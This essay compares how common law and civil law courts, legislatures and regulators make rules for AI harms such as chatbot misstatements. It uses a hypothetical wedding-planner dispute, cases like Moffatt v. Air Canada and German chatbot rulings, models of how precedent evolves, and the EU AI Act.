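# How common law and civil law systems produce rules for AI

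## The two legal traditions and how each makes a rule

Most countries draw on two legal traditions, common law and civil law. In a common law country, such as England, the United States or Canada, the decisions of higher courts are themselves law and bind lower courts. A civil law country, such as Germany or France, starts from codes and statutes, which courts interpret and apply. Civil law is more widespread, and about 150 countries use it in some form. Many of them modeled their codes on the French code of 1804 or the German code of 1900.

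Both traditions face harms that nobody foresaw when the existing rules developed, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy or a model that reproduces parts of a novel from its training data. Judges and legislators can respond in either tradition, but the traditions differ in who usually responds first and in how much one answer counts in later cases that raise the same problem. Those differences lead to competing predictions about which tradition adapts to AI faster and more coherently.

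In a hypothetical dispute, a wedding planner asks the chatbot on a hotel's website whether the hotel allows live bands in its ballroom, and the chatbot says it does. She pays a band a non-refundable deposit of 3,000 (pounds, dollars or euros, depending on the court), then learns from an employee that the hotel has never allowed live music. She books nothing, the band keeps the deposit, and she sues the hotel. Lawyers call her loss pure economic loss because she lost only money, without any injury or damage to her property.

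### In an English or American court

An English judge would ask what kind of claim this is and look for the answer in earlier cases. The nearest line of cases starts with *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1963 House of Lords ruling about a bank that had given a careless credit reference. The Lords accepted that a person who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on it, even if the two have no contract. The bank was not liable, because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The judge would draw on this ruling and later ones that followed it for a list of things the planner has to prove.

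The old cases don't settle whether a chatbot's answer counts as the hotel's statement. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that few AI liability cases have reached the courts. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, tried to fill the gap with a non-binding statement of how English law would probably treat such harms. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects judges to extend existing precedents step by step, by analogy. A court would probably treat the chatbot's words as the company's own if the company presented the chatbot as communicating with its authority. It would be less likely to do so if the company clearly labelled the output as AI-generated and disclaimed any review of it.

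A Canadian tribunal has already decided a dispute much like the planner's. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal member took the elements of negligent misrepresentation from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada case: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The member called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

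In the United States, the planner's claim would fall under state law, so a judge in Ohio would look first to the Ohio Supreme Court's decisions. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American decision on similar facts as of June 2026.

A victory for the planner would at first be worth very little to anyone else. In England, a county court would hear a claim of this size as the court of first instance, which means that it takes the evidence, finds the facts and gives the first decision. Its ruling settles the matter between the planner and the hotel but does not bind any other court. The loser can seek an appeal, and the argument shifts from the facts to the law as a case moves up. An English ruling binds the courts below only if it comes from the High Court or above. American trial courts do not bind other courts either, and the Ohio Supreme Court binds the courts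 of Ohio but not those of Texas.

A ruling that a later court must follow is a binding precedent. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that precedent applies both from higher courts to lower ones and from a court's earlier rulings to its later ones. A court is bound less strictly by its own rulings. In 2022, the US Supreme Court called adherence to its own precedents a "norm but not an inexorable command". Rulings from other countries, other states or lower courts are only persuasive, so a judge may adopt their reasoning but doesn't have to. An English or American judge could cite *Moffatt* as persuasive, though Business Law Today notes that it is not even a court decision.

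Suppose the planner wins in the Court of Appeal, and a second customer sues another hotel, which had placed a notice above its chat window reading "Answers are AI-generated. Please confirm with our staff." The trial judge must follow the Court of Appeal's ruling but may distinguish it, which means declining to apply it because the facts differ in a way that matters. The notice is an obvious candidate for such a difference, since a disclaimer saved the bank in 1963. If the judge accepts the point and higher courts agree, the rule gains a limit that nobody had to draft in advance. If the courts reject it, the rule extends to businesses that post such notices. Common law rules develop through a series of such decisions, and a rule's exact reach may stay uncertain until courts have decided enough disputes.

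### In a German or French court

A German judge would start with section 823 of the civil code. In the English text of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, this section entitles a person to compensation if someone unlawfully injures their "life, body, health, freedom, property or another right". The planner's deposit is none of these. Von Hein (2012) explains in *Culpa in Contrahendo* that German law leaves out most pure economic loss as a policy choice, so that people can act without constant fear of liability. The judge would therefore turn to contract law. Under section 311, as reproduced in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations*, duties between two parties can arise once they begin to negotiate, before any contract exists. If the hotel breached such a duty, the planner can claim her loss unless the hotel proves that it was not at fault.

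The French route is shorter. Article 1240 of the French code, as translated in French Business Law's *Article 1240 of the French Civil Code*, provides that any act "which causes damage to another person" obliges the person at fault to make reparation. This is a general clause, a provision so broad that courts have to work out its meaning case by case. Financial loss counts as damage. The clause that would govern the chatbot dates from 1804; Hautes-alpes.gouv.fr's *Extraits du Code Civil* print the same sentence with that date under its old number, 1382. English tort law, as von Hein notes, has no comparable clause; it has separate grounds of liability with separate histories.

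French law adds more specific articles to the general clause. Article 1112 requires good faith in negotiations, as translated by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker in *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*. If one party is at fault during negotiations, the other can recover its loss but not the profit it expected from the contract. That is enough for the planner, who only wants her deposit back. Article 1112-1 also requires a party to disclose information of decisive importance to the other side. The parties may not limit or exclude this duty, so a notice above the chat window would probably help a French hotel less than an English one.

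In a real German case, a cosmetic clinic's chatbot told a website visitor in 2025 that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title that neither held. A consumer association sought a court order to stop the false claims rather than compensation for a customer. The clinic argued, much as Air Canada had, that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the clinic's conduct. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026.

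Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the association that sued, has published the judgment. The judges started from the Act against Unfair Competition, whose definition of a commercial practice covers any "conduct" of a person for the benefit of a business. To decide whether a chatbot's answer is conduct of the clinic, they turned to earlier rulings. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated the output of a program that assembled contracts as the act of the company behind it. The Hamm judges acknowledged that this program, unlike the chatbot, combined text blocks that people had written. They held that the difference did not matter because both systems answered each user without human involvement and a company had decided to use each system. After the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers with a prompt instruction and a keyword filter, and the judges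 took this as evidence that it had enough control over the chatbot.

The clinic relied on another Federal Court ruling, from 2013, on a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The Hamm judges declined to apply it because it concerned liability as a "disturber", someone who contributes to an infringement without committing it. The Federal Court no longer uses that form of liability in unfair competition law. An English lawyer would call this distinguishing the earlier case.

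The two traditions differ more in how a ruling affects later cases. No statute obliges another German court to follow Hamm, and in general none obliges a lower court to follow even the Federal Court of Justice in a dispute between other parties. Article 5 of the French code goes further and forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. In practice, lower courts follow the supreme courts, because an appeal would otherwise overturn their decisions. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) even describes high court rulings in civil law countries as binding. It finds the contrast in how lawyers argue. Civil law lawyers condense important decisions into short interpretive rules, which they collect in commentaries on the code, while common law lawyers stay much closer to the facts.

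A line of consistent rulings, which lawyers call settled case law or *jurisprudence constante*, carries more weight than any single ruling. Such a line may be forming in Germany on chatbots. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false statement about an association's funding. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held in LG München I (2026) that a search engine's AI summaries are the operator's own content. Unlike an English judge facing a binding precedent, a later German judge who disagrees may say so openly and rule the other way, though an appeals court would likely reverse the decision.

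Common law systems also rely on statutes, and civil law judges also make rules. If the planner had booked the ballroom, an English judge would have started with a statute, the Misrepresentation Act 1967. In 2025 California passed AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, and so settled by statute part of what the Canadian tribunal had to reason out. German judges spent decades developing the liability for negotiations that the legislature wrote into section 311 of the code only in 2002. In 1911, for example, Germany's highest court at the time used contract law to compensate a shopper injured by a falling roll of linoleum before she bought anything, because tort law would have let the shopkeeper off. The traditions still differ in where an argument starts and in how strongly one ruling binds later judges, though some scholars hold that they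 have converged so far that other institutions matter more.

### EU law and regulators

Germany and France are also members of the European Union, which makes law in two main forms. A regulation applies word for word in every member state without a national statute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's AI Act are both regulations. A directive sets a result that member states must reach by a deadline, and each parliament writes its own law to achieve it. The copyright exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining comes from a 2019 directive, so each country has its own version.

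Directives are easy to overlook because their rules appear in national law. Cartwright and colleagues note that a group of French code articles on electronic contracts implements a directive of 2000. National courts must interpret such statutes in line with the directive behind them, so the Hamm judges checked their reading of the German Act against the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. If a directive's meaning is in doubt, a national court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret it.

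Regulators also produce rules in both traditions. A legislature assigns an agency a field and gives it powers, typically to investigate, issue guidance and impose fines, and sometimes to write detailed rules. If the hotel's chatbot misled consumers on a large scale, the US Federal Trade Commission could act against it for deception without waiting for a customer to sue. Under the GDPR, each member state has an authority that can fine companies for misusing personal data. A regulator's guidance does not bind judges, but companies often treat it as the rule because the regulator is the body most likely to take action against them. A company that contests a fine takes it to court, where the case proceeds like any other dispute.

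### Measuring speed and coherence

Which of these routes is faster depends on the endpoint, so a fair comparison needs three measurements, all starting from the first lawsuit or the first bill. One is the time to the first ruling or adopted text. Another is the time to the first binding rule, meaning a rule that must be applied by courts other than the one that issued it. The last is the time until a rule covers the whole market, such as all of the United States or all of the EU.

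The court in Hamm ruled eleven months after the clinic received the association's claim on 10 June 2025. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June 2026. The GDPR took longer to make, but because it is a regulation, it began to apply in every member state at once. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, the EU adopted it more than four years later, in April 2016, and it began to apply in May 2018, more than six years after the proposal.

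In Germany and France, supreme court rulings bind lower courts more in practice than in law, so it makes sense to stop the second clock at the first supreme court ruling that lower courts then follow. Requiring a formally binding ruling would leave the clock running on almost every question that judges answer in those countries, and would exaggerate the difference between the traditions.

Rules are coherent to the extent that courts answer the same question the same way and the rules in force do not contradict each other. German courts have so far agreed in their chatbot rulings, with Hamm, Hamburg and Munich all holding the operator responsible.

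The other test is whether the rules fit together, which they can fail to do even when courts agree on every outcome. In a case about a company's reputation, the Munich court held the search engine liable as a direct disturber. The Hamm court found no room for disturber liability in unfair competition law and treated the clinic as the wrongdoer itself. A false sentence from a chatbot can therefore fall under one legal standard if it harms the company it describes and another if it misleads a consumer. So far both standards have led to liability. A company's precautions protect it only if they satisfy each standard separately, along with any duties that a directive or a regulator adds.

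## The case for precedent: courts adapt old principles one dispute at a time

Supporters of precedent see the piecemeal growth of common law rules as a strength. The judge in the wedding planner's case has to decide only one dispute and doesn't need to foresee every chatbot on every hotel website. Later judges can extend or narrow her reasoning, and the rule should improve as more disputes reach the courts. A statute on chatbots would instead lock in its drafters' guess about how people will use them until a parliament found time to amend it.

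### Why judge-made law might improve

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave this view its best-known philosophical defense in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973. Hayek argued that no lawmaker can gather the knowledge that good rules require, because millions of people each hold a small part of it and often can't put it into words. A lawsuit reveals some of that knowledge by showing a judge where two people's expectations conflicted. The judge then looks for an answer that fits the rules everyone already relies on. Hayek accepted that a line of precedents can reach a dead end and that a legislature may then have to step in.

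In the same year, Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, made the more testable claim that common law rules tend to be efficient. An efficient rule leads people to do what produces the largest total benefit after costs, whoever receives it. Suppose a hotel can correct its chatbot for 500 a year, and the errors would otherwise cost its customers 20,000. The efficient rule makes the hotel liable, because the hotel will then pay for the correction.

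Posner thought that appellate judges had career and other personal incentives to choose efficient rules. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) later acknowledged in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* that considerable research has found judges pursuing political goals instead. Defenders of efficiency therefore needed to explain how efficient rules could emerge even from judges who don't care about efficiency.

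### How lawsuits could remove bad rules

In 1977, George Priest and Paul Rubin each argued that inefficient rules cause more waste than efficient ones and so give people more reason to go to court. If the hotel isn't liable for its chatbot's errors, they go on costing customers 20,000 a year, and sooner or later a customer challenges the rule. If the hotel is liable, it spends 500 to prevent most of the errors, and little remains to dispute. Courts therefore reconsider inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, even if judges can't tell them apart.

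A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that in any given year someone challenges a bad rule with probability 0.4 and a good rule with probability 0.1, and that judges who hear a challenge choose between the two rules at random. A bad rule then gives way to a good one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 a year, and a good rule gives way to a bad one with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In the long run, changes in the two directions must balance. If G is the share of time for which the good rule holds, then

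0.05 × G = 0.2 × (1 − G), so G = 0.8.

The good rule is in force 80% of the time, even though judges pick it in only half of their cases. If judges picked the bad rule in two thirds of cases, the good rule would still be in force two thirds of the time.

The 80% is a long-run figure that takes years to reach. The table shows the chance that the good rule is in force at later dates when the law starts with a bad one. In the first scenario, every challenge ends in a judgment. In the second, half end in a settlement, which leaves the rule unchanged.

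| Years after the bad rule | Every challenge reaches judgment | Half of the challenges settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 46% | 26% |
| 5 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 75% | 59% |
| Long run | 80% | 80% |

If disputes settle at the same rate under both rules, settlement only slows the process. Settlement does more damage if companies pay off the people who might overturn a rule that favors them. If such payments cut the yearly chance of a challenge to the bad rule from 0.4 to 0.1, the good rule would be in force only half the time.

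The calculation also assumes that injured people sue, and many don't. A hotel chain that expects to face the same question a hundred times has good reason to spend heavily on one case, while a customer who has lost a deposit cares only about the deposit. In the litigation models in Rubin's *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982), parties with a stake in future cases have the advantage, whether or not it is efficient for them to win. Suppose the hotels challenge rules they dislike with probability 0.4 a year, and their scattered customers do so with probability 0.1. By the same arithmetic, the hotels' preferred rule is in force 80% of the time, however wasteful it is. Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, calls theories of this kind "demand-side" explanations and notes that scholars have used them to explain both the common law's historic tendency towards efficiency and its more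 recent move away from it.

### What distinguishing adds

Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a different mechanism in *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007). In their model, judges act on their biases, but they change the law by distinguishing earlier cases rather than overruling them. To distinguish a case, a judge has to name a fact that the earlier ruling ignored. The rule then takes that fact into account as well and keeps what the earlier court had learned, which overruling would discard.

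Even a biased judge could improve a rule. Consider the second hotel from the previous section, which had posted a notice above its chat window. Suppose that in 100 future disputes, the website has no notice in 50, a clear notice in 30, and a notice in tiny print in 20. Suppose also that hotels should pay unless the notice was clear. A rule that hotels always pay gets 70 of the disputes right. If a judge who sympathizes with hotels then creates an exception for any notice at all, the rule wrongly excuses hotels in the 20 disputes with tiny print, but it gets the other 80 right.

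Whether the exception improves the score depends on how many notices are in tiny print and how many are clear. If 40 were in tiny print and only 10 were clear, the same exception would lower the score from 90 to 60. Gennaioli and Shleifer claim only that distinguishing improves the law on average, because judges with opposite biases pull the rule in different directions, but each adds a relevant fact.

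In 2003, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine used cross-country evidence to compare two possible reasons why earlier research had linked the origin of a country's legal system to the development of its financial markets. One was that some legal traditions protect investors better against the state, and the other was that some adjust faster to new commercial conditions. Their results favored the second. Their account treats German civil law as adaptable, like common law, and French civil law as rigid, so it does not simply rank common law above civil law. Critics dispute how much such studies of legal origins can show.

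### The argument applied to AI

For AI, the argument starts from timing, because courts can act before legislatures do. Columbia University's *Columbia Law Review Symposium 2019* (2019), the announcement of a conference on common law and AI, describes American courts as "first-movers" in holding the makers and users of AI accountable, because the country had so little legislation on it. The keynote speaker, Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California, published his speech as an essay, *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He objects to the belief that AI remains unregulated until a legislature acts. Tort, property and contract law already applies to people who build or use AI, and it provides "a kind of first-draft regulatory framework" for any new technology.

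Cuéllar relies most on the open-ended concepts of tort law. A court asks whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the conduct was closely enough connected to it. These questions don't depend on a particular technology, so judges can ask them about a driver who relies on an autopilot as easily as about any other driver. American courts have applied old concepts to new technology before. In 1982 an Arizona court had to decide whether a transport company could owe punitive damages for not using information technology to stop its drivers from working excessive hours. In 2003 the Supreme Court of California held that a former employee's emails to Intel's staff did not amount to trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with someone's movable property.

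A court can't judge whether a doctor acted reasonably in following an AI system's advice if nobody can explain what the advice rested on. Cuéllar therefore makes the approach conditional on a standard he calls "relational non-arbitrariness". Someone must be able to defend the decision with reasons, the system must convey to its user some of the complexity and competing values involved, and the people affected must be able to keep debating the decision. He doubts that courts always require this. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge use a computer-generated risk score in sentencing although neither the defendant nor the court knew how the software produced it. The Supreme Court required only a written warning about the score's limits.

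AI can also cause harm through many decisions that are each reasonable. One architect may sensibly rely on an automated design tool, but if every architect does so, the profession may lose the skill to notice the tool's mistakes. Cuéllar thinks judges can weigh such risks when they decide whether a duty exists, though he accepts that some may justify agency regulation. He warns against "common law romanticism" and treats judge-made law as a backstop alongside statutes. His essay is good evidence that courts can start making rules for AI without a new statute, but he doesn't try to show that those rules end up better than a legislature's.

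In *The Case for Regulating Generative AI Through Common Law*, published by Project Syndicate in 2024, S. Alex Yang, a professor of management science and operations at London Business School, and the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argue that the EU's AI Act could impede the development of a technology that depends on human-made content for its training data. They think case-by-case adjudication could handle the problems more effectively. Their argument is close to Hayek's point about knowledge, since a detailed statute is more likely to rest on a wrong guess when nobody yet knows how a technology will develop. However, their argument is a forecast, made before the AI Act began to apply.

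*America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, draws on an analysis by University of Florida students. It reports that American courts have mostly fitted AI into existing doctrines and looked for the people and companies responsible for it. Jamison and Chelle see an advantage in rules that can change as technologies and markets change, whereas European legislation offers some clarity but may soon go out of date. They also admit that litigation is slow and expensive, makes the parties to individual disputes pay for making rules, and leaves businesses with a patchwork of precedents.

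One of Jamison and Chelle's examples fits the theory badly. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a company whose automated hiring system had screened out older applicants. Jamison and Chelle read the case as showing that employers remain responsible, but it settled before any court ruled on that question, so it set no precedent. Other companies may well have changed their behavior anyway, but they did so because they feared an agency, and the argument for precedent depends on court rulings. Several of the remaining examples are trial court rulings, which bind only the parties.

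The same article notes that many of the cases are in California and New York. This concentration might make the rulings more coherent, since a small number of courts see similar disputes repeatedly, but it might also give a few judges much influence over a national industry.

### A test on one American rule

Niblett and colleagues tested the efficiency theory on the economic loss rule, which bars people from suing in tort for purely financial harm. The rule has nothing to do with AI, but it concerns the same kind of loss as the wedding planner's. If a builder installs windows carelessly and rain comes in, the owner has to rely on a contract to recover the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort for any furniture the water ruins.

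The researchers collected all the American state appeals decisions they could find that applied this rule to construction disputes between 1970 and 2005, 461 in all. They chose construction because it is a stable industry that works much the same way in every state, so a rule that was efficient in one state or decade should have been efficient in the others. They considered two candidates for the efficient rule: a complete bar on tort claims, and a bar with only the exceptions that nearly all states accept, such as fraud. If the law was moving towards either rule, courts should have applied the exceptions it excluded less and less often.

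For about twenty years, courts moved toward agreement on the rule. The share of cases in which they made an exception fell until the early 1990s, and exceptions that most states reject had dropped to roughly 10% of cases by the middle of the decade. Then both shares rose again. Niblett and colleagues write that they would have concluded the law had converged if they had written their paper ten years earlier. Over the whole period, courts applied the rule in about 63% of cases, a widely accepted exception in 25%, and an exception that other courts reject in 12%.

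Neighboring states also reached opposite results. Colorado's courts held that builders owe homeowners a duty in tort, while Utah's courts held in a very similar case that they do not. Florida changed its own position on architects in 1999. The researchers attribute part of the late rise in exceptions to changes in the kinds of claims plaintiffs brought, and found that the parties' relative economic power also influenced the law. Litigants drove the law's development, as Priest and Rubin had said, but not towards a single rule. Farnsworth, in *The Economic Loss Rule*, calls the rule a continuing source of "puzzlement and dread for lawyers" because states still draw its boundaries differently. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law guide judges without binding them, has since tried to clarify the rule.

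Defenders reply that judges may know facts about each dispute that a researcher can't recover from a written opinion, so two rulings that look contradictory may both be efficient. Niblett and colleagues concede that their method can't rule this out, but they point out that at least one judge dissented in 19% of the cases that relied on an exception rejected elsewhere, compared with 9% of those that relied on a widely accepted one. If hidden facts justified the unusual rulings, other judges on the same cases, who had access to those facts, should not have disagreed so often.

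A better reply is that the study examined a rule on which courts were unlikely to agree. Levmore (2019), in *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law*, argues that legal systems agree on starting points, such as discouraging theft and negligence, and then differ on the details. He thinks they converge on a rule when it is efficient and also fits people's shared sense of what is right. The economic loss rule leaves some victims of careless work with nothing, which troubles many judges. Niblett and colleagues likewise expect faster agreement on less controversial rules. This reply supports the theory for parts of tort law, but it gives little reason to expect agreement on AI, where people disagree about both what is efficient and what is fair.

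Defenders of precedent can also drop the claim that it produces efficient rules and argue only that it adapts. Perhaps rules for a fast-changing technology should keep changing, in which case it is not a flaw that they don't converge. In the construction cases, the law kept changing although the industry did not, which also counts against this defense, but less heavily than against the efficiency claim. The study doesn't show that legislatures would have done better, since it did not compare them with courts.

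### When the first case is a strange one

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer attacked the theory at an earlier stage, when a judge faces a single dispute. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that this order may produce worse principles. A judge who makes a rule has to estimate what future disputes will look like, and the one in front of her will distort the estimate. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common an event is if an example comes easily to mind, and that a first example keeps influencing their judgment even after a warning. A judge also has to decide who wins, and may adopt whatever rule lets a sympathetic party win.

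Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued the newspaper for libel over an advertisement that supported the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court, which had almost no experience with libel, adopted a rule under which public officials can win only if the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Schauer doubts the judges would have gone so far if they had written a general rule for officials' libel claims without those facts before them. He notes that no other country endorsed the rule in the following forty years. He doesn't say the rule is wrong, and he admits that his examples may be unrepresentative.

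*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Jamison and Chelle also discuss, is an obvious candidate for such a case in AI litigation. It concerns a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot. Very few conversations with chatbots end this way, yet a court that writes a duty of care with this one in mind may write it for all of them. The duty might still be a good one, but the facts of the case may not help a judge tell whether it is.

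Later cases can correct a bad first ruling only if someone brings them, and on this point Schauer directly contradicts Priest and Rubin. Disputes tend to reach an appeals court when both sides think they could win. A clear ruling discourages the side it disfavors from suing, even if the ruling is mistaken, so a bad rule may attract fewer challenges the more clearly a court has stated it. In the earlier calculation, this would lower the 0.4 and could eliminate the good rule's advantage. In a later survey of the research, Rubin reports Gillian Hadfield's objection that judges see only a biased sample of possible disputes, partly because existing rules affect which ones reach court, so judges couldn't steer the law towards efficiency even if they wanted to.

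Emily Sherwin, a law professor at Cornell, accepts most of this criticism but thinks it leaves out what judges do before they rule. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, she observes that a judge searching for precedents and analogies will read about other people's disputes along the way. Even one or two contrasting cases may be enough to reduce the influence of the facts in the current case. Analogies also tend to produce narrow rules, which limits the damage if the judge is wrong. Sherwin concedes that this defense works only as long as judges keep consulting old cases without asking too often whether those cases were right.

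Legislators are prone to the same bias. Schauer cites Megan's Law, the American statute on notifying communities about sex offenders, which followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl. He suspects that courts are more prone to it, because a legislature can consider a shocking example without having to decide who wins. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. He advises judges to decide early cases narrowly and to put off general rules until they have seen more disputes. This would make the first rulings on AI safer, but it would delay the binding rules that companies and victims are waiting for.

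Sherwin's defense applies to civil law judges too, since the Hamm court also studied two earlier disputes before it ruled on the clinic's chatbot. The traditions differ more in how they handle mistakes. Other German courts can ignore a wrong ruling from Hamm, whereas English trial judges must apply a wrong ruling from the Court of Appeal until a higher court or Parliament corrects it.

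## The case for legislation: rules are needed before the harm

A court can't rule on a hiring tool or a chatbot until somebody sues over it. Supporters of legislation think this is too late for many of the harms AI can cause. They want rules that apply before a company puts a system into use (*ex ante*), whereas a claim for damages comes after the harm (*ex post*).

### Harms that reach a court late or never

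In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, the law professor Margot Kaminski lists why AI harms are difficult for liability law to address. They tend to be systemic and large-scale, claimants struggle to prove what caused them, and some are still only risks.

Suppose a hiring tool ranks older applicants lower than they deserve. A rejected applicant can't compare her ranking with anyone else's, so she never learns that she has a claim. Other losses are noticeable but too small to sue over. If a pricing program overcharges two million customers by 5 euros each, they lose 10 million euros in total, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover 5. American class actions can combine such claims, but only after somebody notices the overcharge. A statute can require the company to test the program before using it and keep records for inspectors, so that finding the problem doesn't depend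 on a victim noticing it.

Liability also deters less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company with assets of 1 billion runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100 billion in damage. The expected damage is 100 million, but the company can't pay more than 1 billion, so its expected cost is only 1 million. It has no financial reason to spend 20 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though this would prevent five times that amount in expected damage.

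Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* accepts this point for risks too large to insure, but proposes to repair liability law. Under its proposal, if an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the company would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. This works only if a small accident comes before the large one and somebody sues over it. More generally, according to Kolt (2024), leading AI developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

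### What legislatures and agencies can do that courts can't

The lawyer Matthew Scherer made an early version of the argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), which compared legislatures, agencies and courts. Legislatures have democratic legitimacy but little technical expertise. Agencies consist of specialists, as the philosopher John Danaher notes in a summary of Scherer's article for IEET, a technology ethics institute, and can study a whole industry before anything goes wrong. Courts are experienced at assigning responsibility for harm, but they hear two sides argue about one past event, and neither side has to speak for other people the ruling will affect.

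Scherer proposed a statute that would create an agency to certify AI systems. The makers of certified systems would face only limited liability, while the makers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable, that is, liable even if they were not at fault. Judges would still decide on compensation, and the threat of lawsuits would push companies towards certification.

Some choices also seem to belong to elected bodies. Facial recognition cameras in train stations may help the police find a violent suspect, but they also record where everyone else goes. A court can decide whether the police violated one traveler's rights, but it is a political question how much privacy the whole population should give up for more safety. Voters can remove legislators whose answer they dislike.

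### When a precise rule pays for itself

Companies also want to know what the law requires before they build a system. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) worked out when telling them is worth the cost. He distinguishes rules, which lawmakers spell out before people act ("a business must display a warning in 14-point type above its chat window"), from standards, which a court or agency spells out afterwards ("a business must take reasonable care that its chatbot does not mislead customers"). A rule usually costs more to write, but a standard costs more to use because each company needs advice on what "reasonable" means and each court has to work it out. Rules are therefore worth the extra cost when the same situation comes up often.

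Suppose a precise rule costs 10 million to research, negotiate and draft, and saves 50,000 in each dispute. It pays for itself after

10,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 200 disputes.

If technology forces a complete rewrite every three years, those 200 disputes must arise within three years, or about 67 a year. The table shows the net saving for rules that last three and ten years.

| Disputes a year | Rule lasts three years | Rule lasts ten years |
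|---|---|---|
| 20 | −7 million | 0 |
| 70 | +0.5 million | +25 million |
| 200 | +20 million | +90 million |

The threshold depends on what else the calculation includes. Most companies never end up in court but still pay for legal advice. If the rule saves 1,000 of them 5,000 each, it recovers half its cost and needs only 100 disputes. A revision may also cost less than the original. If it costs 2 million, 40 disputes justify it. But an outdated rule produces wrong results. If these cost 30,000 per dispute on average, the saving shrinks to 20,000 and the threshold rises to 500.

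The cost argument for legislation is weaker in a common law country if a suitable case reaches a higher court soon, because a binding ruling can turn a standard into something close to a rule. Suppose the Court of Appeal settles what reasonable care requires of a chatbot after 60 disputes, and later parties save the same 50,000 by relying on its ruling. A statute would then have saved money only in the first 60 disputes, for a total of 3 million, which would not justify its cost of 10 million. But a ruling may never come for the rejected job applicant, who never sues. In Germany or France, companies may need a line of rulings to get the certainty that a single binding ruling provides.

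However, Kaplow's distinction doesn't match the two traditions neatly. The French clause on fault is a standard, although a legislature wrote it, and some precedents are as precise as any statute.

### The AI Act from proposal to law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023), the Commission's impact assessment named five features of AI as "problem drivers": opacity, complexity, autonomous behavior, continuous adaptation and unpredictability, and dependence on data. The Commission also wanted to prevent member states from passing conflicting laws and to give companies enough certainty to invest.

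The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behavior. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, must manage the risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and have the system assessed for compliance with the Act before they sell it. Lighter duties apply to chatbots and AI-generated images, mainly so that people know they are dealing with AI. Park objects that the Act treats high-risk systems too uniformly, since a system with a safety problem and a system with a bias problem must both meet every requirement.

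This approach is a form of risk regulation, and the drafters built it on the EU's product safety law. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that risk regulation brings "policy baggage" from other fields. Regulators who use it tend to fix a technology so that companies can use it, and may never consider whether companies should use it at all. It handles hard-to-measure harms badly, and it can present political decisions as technical ones, which weakens the democratic argument for legislation. It usually doesn't compensate the injured; the EU left that to national law and separate directives on liability.

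In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) finds a gap in the AI Act, which targets tangible harms such as discrimination but does little about the gradual damage that chatbots may do to public debate. Rules written in advance may therefore miss thinly spread harm, as courts do, if the drafters cannot measure it.

Howell (2024) makes a more basic objection in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute. Risk management requires people to identify possible outcomes in advance, which she argues nobody can do for generative AI. She concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that rules for specific uses are a better response than general ones.

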